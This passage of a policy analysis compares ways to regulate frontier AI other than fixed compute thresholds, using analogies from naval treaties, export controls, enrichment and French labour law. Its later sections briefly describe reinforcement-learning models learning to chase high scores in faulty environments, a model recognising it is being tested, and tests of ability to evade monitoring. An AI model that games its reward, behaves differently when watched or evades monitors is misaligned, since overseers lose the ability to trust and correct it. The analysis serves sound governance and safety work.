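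A bigger gap was that the treaty didn't limit aircraft, as Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025) notes. Over the next two decades, carriers of the same weight became more powerful as metal aircraft that could sink a battleship replaced fabric-covered biplanes. AI models can similarly gain ability after training, through longer reasoning and better tools.

Italy and Japan cheated by building cruisers that exceeded the treaty's 10,000-ton limit by roughly a tenth or more. The treaty gave no country the right to inspect another's ships, and Britain got a good look at one of the Italian cruisers, *Gorizia*, only because an explosion forced it into dry dock at Gibraltar in 1936.

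The battleship limits lasted almost 15 years. They ended because Japan no longer accepted a smaller navy than Britain's or America's. Japan gave notice in 1934, the limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and it began building the 64,000-ton *Yamato* in 1937. Tonnage was still a reasonable guide to a battleship's strength then.

Ships are easier to limit than training runs. A battleship took several years to build, in a dockyard that foreign agents could watch, and a navy couldn't simply copy a finished one. Ships also improved much more slowly, gaining five knots of speed in 14 years, while algorithms need a third as much compute each year for the same result.

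### Supercomputers and their speed

The United States restricted exports of supercomputers because they could help other countries design nuclear weapons, break codes and run military operations. Officials rated the computers' speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), but speed was a doubtful measure of military danger. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) point out that the designers of the first atomic weapons used slide rules, and that simulating a nuclear explosion also takes closely guarded data from real tests. A fast computer was most useful to countries that had already tested nuclear weapons, because it let them test less and hide their progress.

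In 1992, exporters needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000–12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times that limit. The table shows how the limit rose for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

| Date | Computers that needed a licence |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | Above 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | Above 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | Above 20,000 MTOPS |
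| August 2000 | Above 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | Above 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | Above 190,000 MTOPS |

That is a 27-fold rise in six years, or about 1.7-fold a year. The limit followed what manufacturers were selling. In the Federal Register (2000), the government justified the 28,000 MTOPS limit by saying that computers that powerful were so widely available that no lower limit would be realistic or enforceable. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, adds that officials expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be common by early 2001, and set the limit just above that rating.

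Military danger had little influence on the export limit. GAO counted 172 known military uses for computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's report to Congress covered only 22 of them. When the limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS, GAO again called for more thorough analysis in *Export Controls* (2002).

Even frequent revision wasn't fast enough. A 1997 law required the president to wait six months after reporting to Congress before raising the level at which exporters had to notify the government of a sale. By the time the 28,000 notification level took effect on 26 February 2001, the government had already announced the licence limit of 85,000.

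Buyers could also get a supercomputer's power by connecting ordinary computers that were not subject to the controls. By May 1999, engineers had built clusters this way that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the president announced 15 months later. One such cluster was at a research centre in India, one of the restricted countries. GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective, though it also reported that clusters were harder to run than to build.

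The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, has a more favorable view of MTOPS. The bureau wrote in *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) that the measure "worked effectively for more than a decade". MTOPS may have ranked individual machines tolerably well for most of that time, but GAO was assessing whether the controls kept computing power away from other countries' armed forces.

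By 2006, MTOPS had also become a poor way to rank machines, because it overrated ordinary processors relative to those in specialised supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with a measure agreed by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. The new formula counts only high-precision calculations and multiplies the total by 0.9 for specialised vector processors and 0.3 for all others.

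The new measure excluded ordinary clusters by design. In the bureau's examples, a Cray supercomputer with 4,096 processors scores 6.4. A cluster of 1,024 four-processor servers, connected over an ordinary office network, has the same number of processors running at the same speed, but it scores only 0.006 because the formula counts a single server however many there are. The cluster would be much slower than the Cray on some jobs, but nowhere near a thousand times slower on work that is easy to divide. Officials could stop the sale of a Cray but had little hope of controlling servers that any office might buy.

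The new limit has had to rise as well. It went from 12.5 to 16 in September 2017, according to the trade journal WorldECR (2017). A company commenting on the October 2022 chip rules said the limit was 29 and would soon be 70.

Inspecting how buyers used the computers could have made up for a weak measure, and it sometimes worked. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory by evading the licence rules, and agreed after two years of negotiations to move them to a civilian centre. But China allowed no visits until 1998. By January 2002, American officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for computers that were no longer fast enough to need a licence.

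A training threshold covers every operation in a run, however many machines share the work, so clustering doesn't get around it. But the history still shows how hard it is to restrict equipment that has become ordinary.

### Nvidia's chips for China

Under the American rules of October 2022, an AI chip needed a licence for export to China only if it reached both of two limits. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, measured as the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a rate of data exchange with other chips of 600 gigabytes a second. Both measures were sensible stand-ins for the ability to train large models, since training takes a great deal of calculation and constant communication between chips.

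Nvidia's A100 reached both limits, with a processing performance of 4,992 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second. A chip had to fall below only one limit to escape the restrictions, and lowering the transfer rate reduced the chip's usefulness less. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but transferred data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later modified its newer H100 in the same way to make the H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3.

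The government closed this gap a year later. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was dropping the condition on data transfer, so any data-centre chip with a processing performance of 4,800 now needed a licence, however slowly it transferred data. Officials said the revised rule would cover both the A800 and the H800, Export Compliance Daily reported.

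Buyers could still have replaced each restricted chip with two or three smaller ones that stayed below the performance limit of 4,800. To prevent this, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also added a limit on performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a performance of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more.

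Suppose a chip has a performance of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimetres. Its density is 6, so it needs a licence. If the designer spreads the same performance over 800 square millimetres, the density falls to 3 and the exporter only has to notify the government before selling it to China. Avoiding the licence this way is expensive because each chip uses twice as much silicon.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a processing performance of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which exporting a chip of its density would have required notifying the US government. The government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, 18 months after the revised rules came out, but later moved back towards allowing sales.

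These revisions were quick partly because the bureau could issue a rule first and ask for comments afterwards. Some companies complained that the 2022 rule was confusing, and one thought officials had seemed unprepared to explain it. The bureau replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. The supercomputer rules had the opposite problem, because the six-month wait for Congress kept limits in place after they had stopped making sense.

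Nvidia's chips are better evidence that companies may deliberately avoid a limit than that limits gradually lose their effect as technology improves. Nvidia sold a few products with published specifications, so officials could see exactly how it had complied. But an AI developer that redesigned a training run to stay below a legal threshold might leave no public sign of it.

### Uranium enrichment and its electricity bill

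In uranium enrichment, size served as a clue for intelligence agencies rather than as a legal limit. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the type that sustains a chain reaction, and a bomb usually needs a share of around 90%. The main American method for raising that share, gaseous diffusion, pumped uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The first large plant, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, was about half a mile long. Agencies could therefore look for secret programmes by searching for very big buildings with very big power supplies.

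Gas centrifuges, which separate the uranium by spinning it, made that clue much less useful. Diffusion takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours for each standard unit of enrichment work, and a modern centrifuge takes about 50. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units. Doing that in a year would require an average of 1.4 megawatts with diffusion, though in practice diffusion plants were far larger. Centrifuges could do it with less than 30 kilowatts, about as much as two dozen American homes use.

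Engineers wanted centrifuges mainly because they made enrichment cheaper. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands built commercial centrifuge plants in the 1970s, so the clue had been useful for about 30 years. The plants' small size also suited governments that wanted to hide them. Iran built its Fordow plant inside a mountain, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, and declared it only in September 2009, when Western intelligence agencies already knew about it.

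Secrecy didn't keep the better method from spreading. The United States had persuaded its allies to classify centrifuge research from 1960. In the mid-1970s, A. Q. Khan, an engineer working in the Netherlands, took designs home to Pakistan, and his network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Even heavy electricity use did not guarantee discovery. In the 1980s, Iraq secretly enriched uranium by electromagnetic separation, an old method that consumes enormous amounts of power. Inspectors learned how big the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War.

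The International Atomic Energy Agency responded by strengthening its inspections. Its inspectors already measured the uranium at declared sites. Countries that accept the Additional Protocol of 1997 also let them visit more places and take surface samples, in which a few particles can reveal enrichment. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran went further by limiting how many centrifuges Iran could use, which models it could use and how much enriched uranium it could keep. A limit on the number of centrifuges alone would have weakened as Iran built better ones. Inspectors also monitored centrifuge production and the supply of uranium ore, so a secret plant would have needed secret sources of both. The agreement began to break down after the United States left it in 2018.

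A centrifuge resembles a more efficient training method, because both reach the same result with much less of what outsiders can see. But their products differ. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium, and stealing some leaves less behind, whereas a thief can copy a model's parameters without removing anything. Centrifuges also need special metals and precision parts, which exporters can control, while a better algorithm needs only people who understand it and chips they may already own.

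### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labour laws apply to firms with 50 or more employees. In the years economists have studied most closely, such a firm had to have a works council and a health and safety committee, and had to prepare a formal plan if it laid off ten or more people at once. The number of employees is a proxy for both how many workers need protection and how easily the firm can bear the cost.

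*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to measure how they respond to the rules. Far more firms stop just short of 50 employees than one would expect from the number of firms at nearby sizes. The paper estimates that the rules cost the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. It puts the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP in its main case, where wages adjust only partly, and at 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These estimates come from an economic model and depend on its assumptions much more than the clustering below 50 employees does.

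Only firms near a threshold have a reason to stay below it. Suppose duties that start at 50 employees cost a firm €30,000 a year, and each extra employee brings in €5,000 of profit. A firm with 49 employees that could grow to 53 would gain €20,000 and lose €30,000, so it would stay at 49. If it could grow to 70, it would gain €105,000, so it would grow and accept the duties. Similarly, a developer might trim a training run from 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to just under a 10^26 threshold, but would be much less likely to cut one planned at 10^27.

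French governments have kept the threshold at 50 employees but changed how it works. Since 2020, several duties have applied only to firms that stay above the threshold for five years in a row, which gives growing firms less reason to stay below it. The threshold for works councils dates from 1946 and still separates the firms the law is meant for from most of the others.

The 50-employee threshold has lasted because technology doesn't change how many workers a firm of that size has to protect. An AI developer that stays just below a compute threshold may give up very little, because better algorithms can restore the lost performance within months. A five-year delay would also make no sense for a model that is dangerous on the day of its release.

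### Avoidance, progress and inspection

| Limit or clue | What weakened it most | What governments did | How long it stayed useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of battleships | Political rivalry, with some cheating | Negotiated further treaties | Almost 15 years |
| Speed of supercomputers | Faster ordinary computers, and clusters of them | Kept raising the limit, then changed the measure | A few months to about four years for each limit |
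| The 2022 limits on AI chips | Deliberate redesign | Removed the loophole after a year | About a month |
| Size and power use of enrichment plants | A cheaper method | Strengthened inspections | About 30 years |
| 50 employees in France | Firms staying small | Delayed some of the duties | Still in use |

Governments had more success against deliberate avoidance than against ordinary technical progress. When Nvidia found a gap in the 2022 rules, officials could identify the condition it had used and remove it. When desktops passed 195 MTOPS, the supercomputer limits covered a level of computing power that was no longer rare, and there was no loophole to close. Compute thresholds are in a similar position. Models such as Anthropic's have fallen below them because of better methods, with no sign that developers were trying to avoid them.

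The supercomputer limits are therefore the closest match, but officials only had to raise them. They did so as fast computers became common, and each increase freed manufacturers from paperwork they had complained about. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise an AI threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Raising it would please developers and let more dangerous models through, and lowering it would cover companies that have never been regulated.

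Governments have found it harder to tighten limits than to loosen them. The naval powers took eight years, including one failed conference, to limit their total cruiser tonnage. The chip rules show that a government can tighten a limit within a year, but in that case a single agency could act alone, and the rules directly affected only a few chip designers. Of the three AI laws described earlier, only the EU's lets officials change the compute figure without new legislation.

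The speed of progress matters as much as the procedure for revising a limit. American officials raised the supercomputer limit five times between 1996 and 2002, nearly once a year, and clusters still outpaced it. A compute threshold revised yearly would also fall behind if the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell to a third of its previous level each year.

Inspection made up for a weak measure only in the nuclear case, and only where governments consented to it. Nuclear inspectors could examine the dangerous material itself, however it had been produced. Supercomputer inspectors had to work out what buyers at hundreds of sites were using general-purpose machines for, and they fell behind. Data centre inspectors would have the same difficulty telling what the chips were computing. Learning what a model can do requires testing it, and testing a closed model requires the developer's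 cooperation or a legal power to demand access.

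## What could regulators use instead of a fixed compute threshold?

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. Regulators could adjust the threshold, or base rules on a developer's spending, its models' test results or their pretraining loss. How well each option works depends partly on whether frontier capability gains become steeply more expensive or better methods keep them affordable, as they seem to have done in 2026.

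### Moving the threshold

Legislators could write a schedule of future reductions into the law. If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, the law could divide the threshold by three every year without another vote. But the schedule would depend on a forecast of algorithmic progress, and any error would compound each year. If algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year, the ability will still take 3 × 10^25 FLOP after three years, but the threshold will have fallen to 3.7 × 10^24 and officials will be reading reports on many harmless models. If the law assumes 1.5-fold progress and algorithms improve 3-fold, the threshold will be eight times too high after three years and will miss dangerous models.

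A schedule that lowers the threshold to keep up with today's fast algorithmic progress would be too strict if frontier gains became more expensive because that progress slowed. If returns to scale worsened instead, the schedule would work as well as before, since worse returns wouldn't affect how much compute it takes to match an old model.

The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but sets no schedule. It lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. These can justify changing the threshold in opposite directions, so the Commission would first have to decide which danger the threshold is meant to address.

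A threshold could also follow the frontier, for example by covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. If that run took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 3 × 10^25. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the threshold would rise to 7.5 × 10^26 in two years. Models more capable than any that exist now could then fall below it. If gains became so expensive that budgets froze, the threshold would stop rising and go out of date like any fixed one.

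One developer could raise this threshold for everyone with a single very large training run. A run of 10^27 FLOP would raise it to 10^26, which would exempt most of the Claude models released in 2026. The regulator would also need the leading developer's compute count, which is closely guarded. Publishing the threshold would reveal that count, since anyone could multiply the threshold by ten.

Thresholds based on test scores would avoid both problems. A law might cover every model within 14 points of the best one on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the rate since reasoning models appeared, 14 points is about a year's progress. If the frontier slowed to 7 points a year, a leading model would stay covered for two years. A relative threshold like this suits dangers that come from being ahead of others, such as cyber attacks. Some dangers, such as help with biological weapons, don't fade when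 better models appear, so the law would also need to cover any model above a fixed score.

### Regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers as organisations, instead of regulating individual models above a compute threshold. The trigger could be, for example, a developer's yearly spending on AI research. Risk depends partly on a company's security, internal use of AI and research practices, which are not specific to any one model.

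A law that applied to companies spending more than $1 billion a year on research would cover OpenAI, with its $19 billion research budget, no matter how little compute its final training runs used. Research spending also includes the experiments, failed runs and synthetic data that a count of training FLOP can leave out. If frontier gains became more expensive, companies that kept pursuing them would exceed the threshold by even more, and companies that waited for better algorithms would still have large research budgets.

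The spending trigger is much less effective for companies catching up to the leaders. In the earlier example, a company could match a $500 million model for $7.8 million after three steps, far below any spending line meant for the largest developers. Cheaper gains would put more dangerous abilities within reach of companies the law doesn't cover. A spending trigger therefore works better for new dangerous abilities than for old ones that have become cheap to reproduce.

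Revenue is easier to check but is a worse indicator of danger. For example, a rule based only on revenue would have exempted Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion that year without a product to sell.

Financial auditors could verify much of a company's research spending. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so it already has to publish audited accounts. Deciding what counts as AI research is difficult when the same chips serve customers and run experiments, or when a developer sits inside a much larger company like Alphabet. The law would also have to count research by affiliates, and put a market price on computing that an investor supplies at a discount.

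Regulators could use a company's research as a trigger and also limit it. In addition to audited disclosures, Larsen and Dean propose capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. But the amount of research compute allowed would grow with the company's total. A company with a million chips could use 150,000 for this research, and if it bought two million more to serve customers, it could use 450,000.

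### Testing for dangerous abilities

A law could apply its strictest duties only when a model shows a dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers test whether a model could help someone develop biological weapons. The developers have novices carry out a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises the success rate. Some developers also specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without enough safeguards.

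Such a trigger would cover a dangerous model whether it cost $10 million or $10 billion to train, but the measurement is imprecise. Suppose five of 50 novices succeed without the model and 15 of 50 succeed with it. The improvement is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points. If the legal threshold were 15 points, officials couldn't tell whether the model had exceeded it.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that by early 2026, models were close to exhausting METR's set of tasks for measuring time horizons. Passing nearly every task shows that a model is strong, but it can't show that the model's abilities are below a dangerous level. If frontier gains became more expensive, models would exhaust each set of tasks more slowly, giving testers longer to build harder ones.

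A model's abilities can also grow after the test. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, a paper led by researchers at Google DeepMind, describe three sources of improvement outside the base model:

- *Inference gain* comes from using more compute to answer. One technique let a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters perform on a par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
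- *Systems gain* comes from tools, elaborate instructions or teams of agents. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combines a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw.
- *Asset gain* comes from things the developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data. The paper cites research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute.

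In the Qwen example, a small model caught up with older ones but didn't advance the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept that rules for models remain necessary, and they leave open how much future progress will come from outside the model. But gains from outside the model are cheap compared with pretraining. If pretraining became much more expensive, developers and users would have more reason to look for these gains, and pre-release tests would miss more of what a model could eventually do.

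The paper suggests asking what people with a given budget could get out of a model in a given time, instead of looking for its absolute limit. The answer then depends on inference prices. Suppose a model needs $100,000 of inference per attempt to carry out a serious cyber attack, and a regulator decides that few criminals could pay that. A year later, the same attack would cost about $7,700 at Roodman's 13-fold yearly fall in price, or $50,000 at Zhu's slower rate. The regulator would have to retest the model as prices fell, even if its parameters never changed. Each test would also become more expensive if the best performance came to depend on very heavy inference.

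Rules for models could be only part of the answer. Goemans and colleagues discuss additional rules for the systems built on models, the companies that provide them, the AI agents that act for people, and the cloud services that run them. Cloud rules could reach someone who rents thousands of chips to run an attack, but not someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

Government institutes such as CAISI and AISI could run these tests if they had access to unreleased models. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block training or release when the risk is unacceptable. Lifland supports both proposals but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still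 so immature.

### A limit on pretraining loss

Unlike a fixed compute threshold, a limit on a model's loss wouldn't weaken as algorithms improved, because better algorithms lower loss even when training compute stays the same. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed loss as a shared measure of progress for frontier developers. Under the proposal's central passage, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would commit not to cross a limit, based on loss "and other measurements", until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

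Pachocki expects models with a loss of about 0.68–0.70 on OpenAI's data to have further transformative capabilities, though he doesn't know which. The main attraction of his proposal is that it doesn't require knowing, whereas people can only test for abilities they have thought of. Its weakness is that nobody knows where to set the limit. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

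OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November, according to 机器之心. At the fast rate Cotra and Denain found for 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the slower rate of 2022–2025, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and almost two and a half years to reach 0.68. A loss limit would thus stop a developer sooner if gains stayed cheap and later if they became expensive, without anyone having to revise the number.

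The compute needed to reach the limit depends on the irreducible loss, or floor. If the floor is 0.65, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 cuts the reducible loss from 0.11 to 0.05, which takes about 160 times as much effective compute with the exponent used earlier (α = 0.155). If the floor is 0.40, the same fall takes only about three times as much. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki himself lists the unknown floor among the proposal's difficulties.

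Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because companies test on different code and their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 180 on a passage. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens, its loss per token is 0.72, and if the other divides it into 300, its loss per token is 0.60. A limit of 0.70 would stop the second model and allow the first, although they predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove that difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test set, though it would have to keep the text out of everyone's training data.

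### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan answered on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 机器之心 gives the fullest account of the drawbacks.

A strong objection to a loss threshold is that loss does not reflect the capability gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but their scores on the index given earlier are 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score. A rule barring models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

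A developer can also easily make its loss look worse. It could change how training winds down, give the model additional training goals, or let the format of the test data differ from that of the training data. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so they wouldn't notice. If a model gave each correct token just 5% less probability, its loss would rise by 0.05, enough to hide a fall from 0.75 to 0.70. By contrast, a developer could get a low score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or deliberately misreporting the results.

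Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. It could be very capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter. They expect auditors to catch such a crude trick by reading the training code and data. Auditors might also give a model extra training to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. But a company may have good reasons to change its tokenizer or to train for something other than predicting the next token, and even an expert might not know whether to call such a change cheating.

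The third objection is that a cap on pretraining could push developers towards a riskier method, applying far more reinforcement learning to a smaller base model. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks used for this training. If an environment rewards the wrong behaviour, heavy training can teach the model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

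Kaplan supports this objection with audit scores for four Claude models that entered post-training in the same batch. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

He calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. The comparison is also indirect. Larger base models behaved better, but researchers would need to vary the amount of reinforcement learning on each one to test his claim.

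Lowering loss also carries a risk, because OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models would also improve, and considers a cap on pretraining alone the greater risk. No published experiment directly compares the two risks.

If returns to pretraining worsened, developers could make the same shift to reinforcement learning even without a cap, because they would spend their money on whichever training stage still gave good returns. Loss would level off above the limit while capability kept rising, so the companies' promise would achieve very little even though they kept it.

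If gains stay cheap, the danger comes when the loss limit ends. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep discovering better methods that they weren't allowed to use. With algorithms improving threefold a year, a developer could make a sudden ninefold jump in efficiency after a two-year limit. A thief or a rival could also use the methods before the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict algorithmic research as well, but they support a loss limit even without that restriction because it would give people more time. METR's Tenobrus, whom Mowshowitz quotes, is unsure that loss is the right measure but considers it much better than compute alone.

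Pachocki doesn't name anyone to judge whether companies are keeping to the limits. Outside auditors would need access to the training code, the data and the base model, because a company's own loss figure would be too easy to change.

### Several measures and people on the inside

Kaplan prefers to keep loss as an early warning and combine it with three other measures: the finished model's general capability, targeted tests of its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how far people remain involved. A company that held down its loss and relied on reinforcement learning would still show up in the capability score. One that kept a strong model private would show up in the measure of AI research speedup, if someone could see inside the company.

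For this, Amodei relies on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to having them, according to 机器之心. They could test unreleased models, inspect training environments and check a loss figure against the company's own records. But evaluators may hesitate to report something damaging if the company can choose them and end the arrangement. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to admit them. A regulator could strengthen that requirement by appointing the evaluators and receiving their reports directly.

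Evaluators need time to test a new model before the company starts using it. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60–90 days during which a significantly more capable model could not help improve future models. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

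A 60-day waiting period slows development most when models improve fastest. A company that trains a new frontier model every two months would always be doing its research with an older one. If higher costs stretched the gap between new models to two years, the wait would take up only 8% of it.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a way to verify the start date. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact parameters, and could use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. The auditor could later confirm that the model in use was the one registered, without ever holding a copy of it. The hash wouldn't reveal secret use during the wait, so someone would still have to inspect the company's computer logs.

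### Slowing down without a law

Some developers say they have already slowed down voluntarily. In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in November that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Their essay did not name an outside verifier.

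Anthropic then announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company needed the time to better protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment, and that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period after training each model that advances the frontier (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

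Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it will set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Their assessments differ so much because delaying one training run doesn't stop research. Leaving 290,000 chips idle for six weeks would waste about $585 million at the rental price used earlier, but Anthropic can use its chips for experiments, reinforcement learning or customers in the meantime.

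Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have moved on to later training anyway. Embedded evaluators could find out by comparing the original training schedule with how the company actually used its chips.

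Steeper costs would make a joint delay more attractive, since every company could postpone a huge expense without falling behind the others. The naval powers had a similar reason to stop building battleships in 1922. A company that delayed alone would still risk losing its lead, and it would have more rivals close enough to overtake it if gains stayed cheap.

The table compares these measures under the two cost paths.

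| Rule | If frontier gains become costlier | If they stay affordable | Who would verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold lowered on a schedule | Too strict if algorithms slow | Keeps up if the forecast is right | Regulator, using developers' compute records |
| Threshold tied to the largest run | Stops rising if budgets freeze | Can miss efficient frontier models | Regulator, using the leader's compute records |
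| Research-spending trigger | Covers the leaders | Covers the leaders but misses cheap copies | Financial auditors |
| Capability tests | More time to build tests, but costlier ones if inference grows | Tests wear out sooner | Government institutes or licensed testers |
| Loss limit | Reached late, and may miss reinforcement learning | Reached early, with unused methods building up | Technical auditors with access to code and data |
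| Waiting period | Small effect | Larger effect | Auditor holding the hashes, and embedded evaluators |
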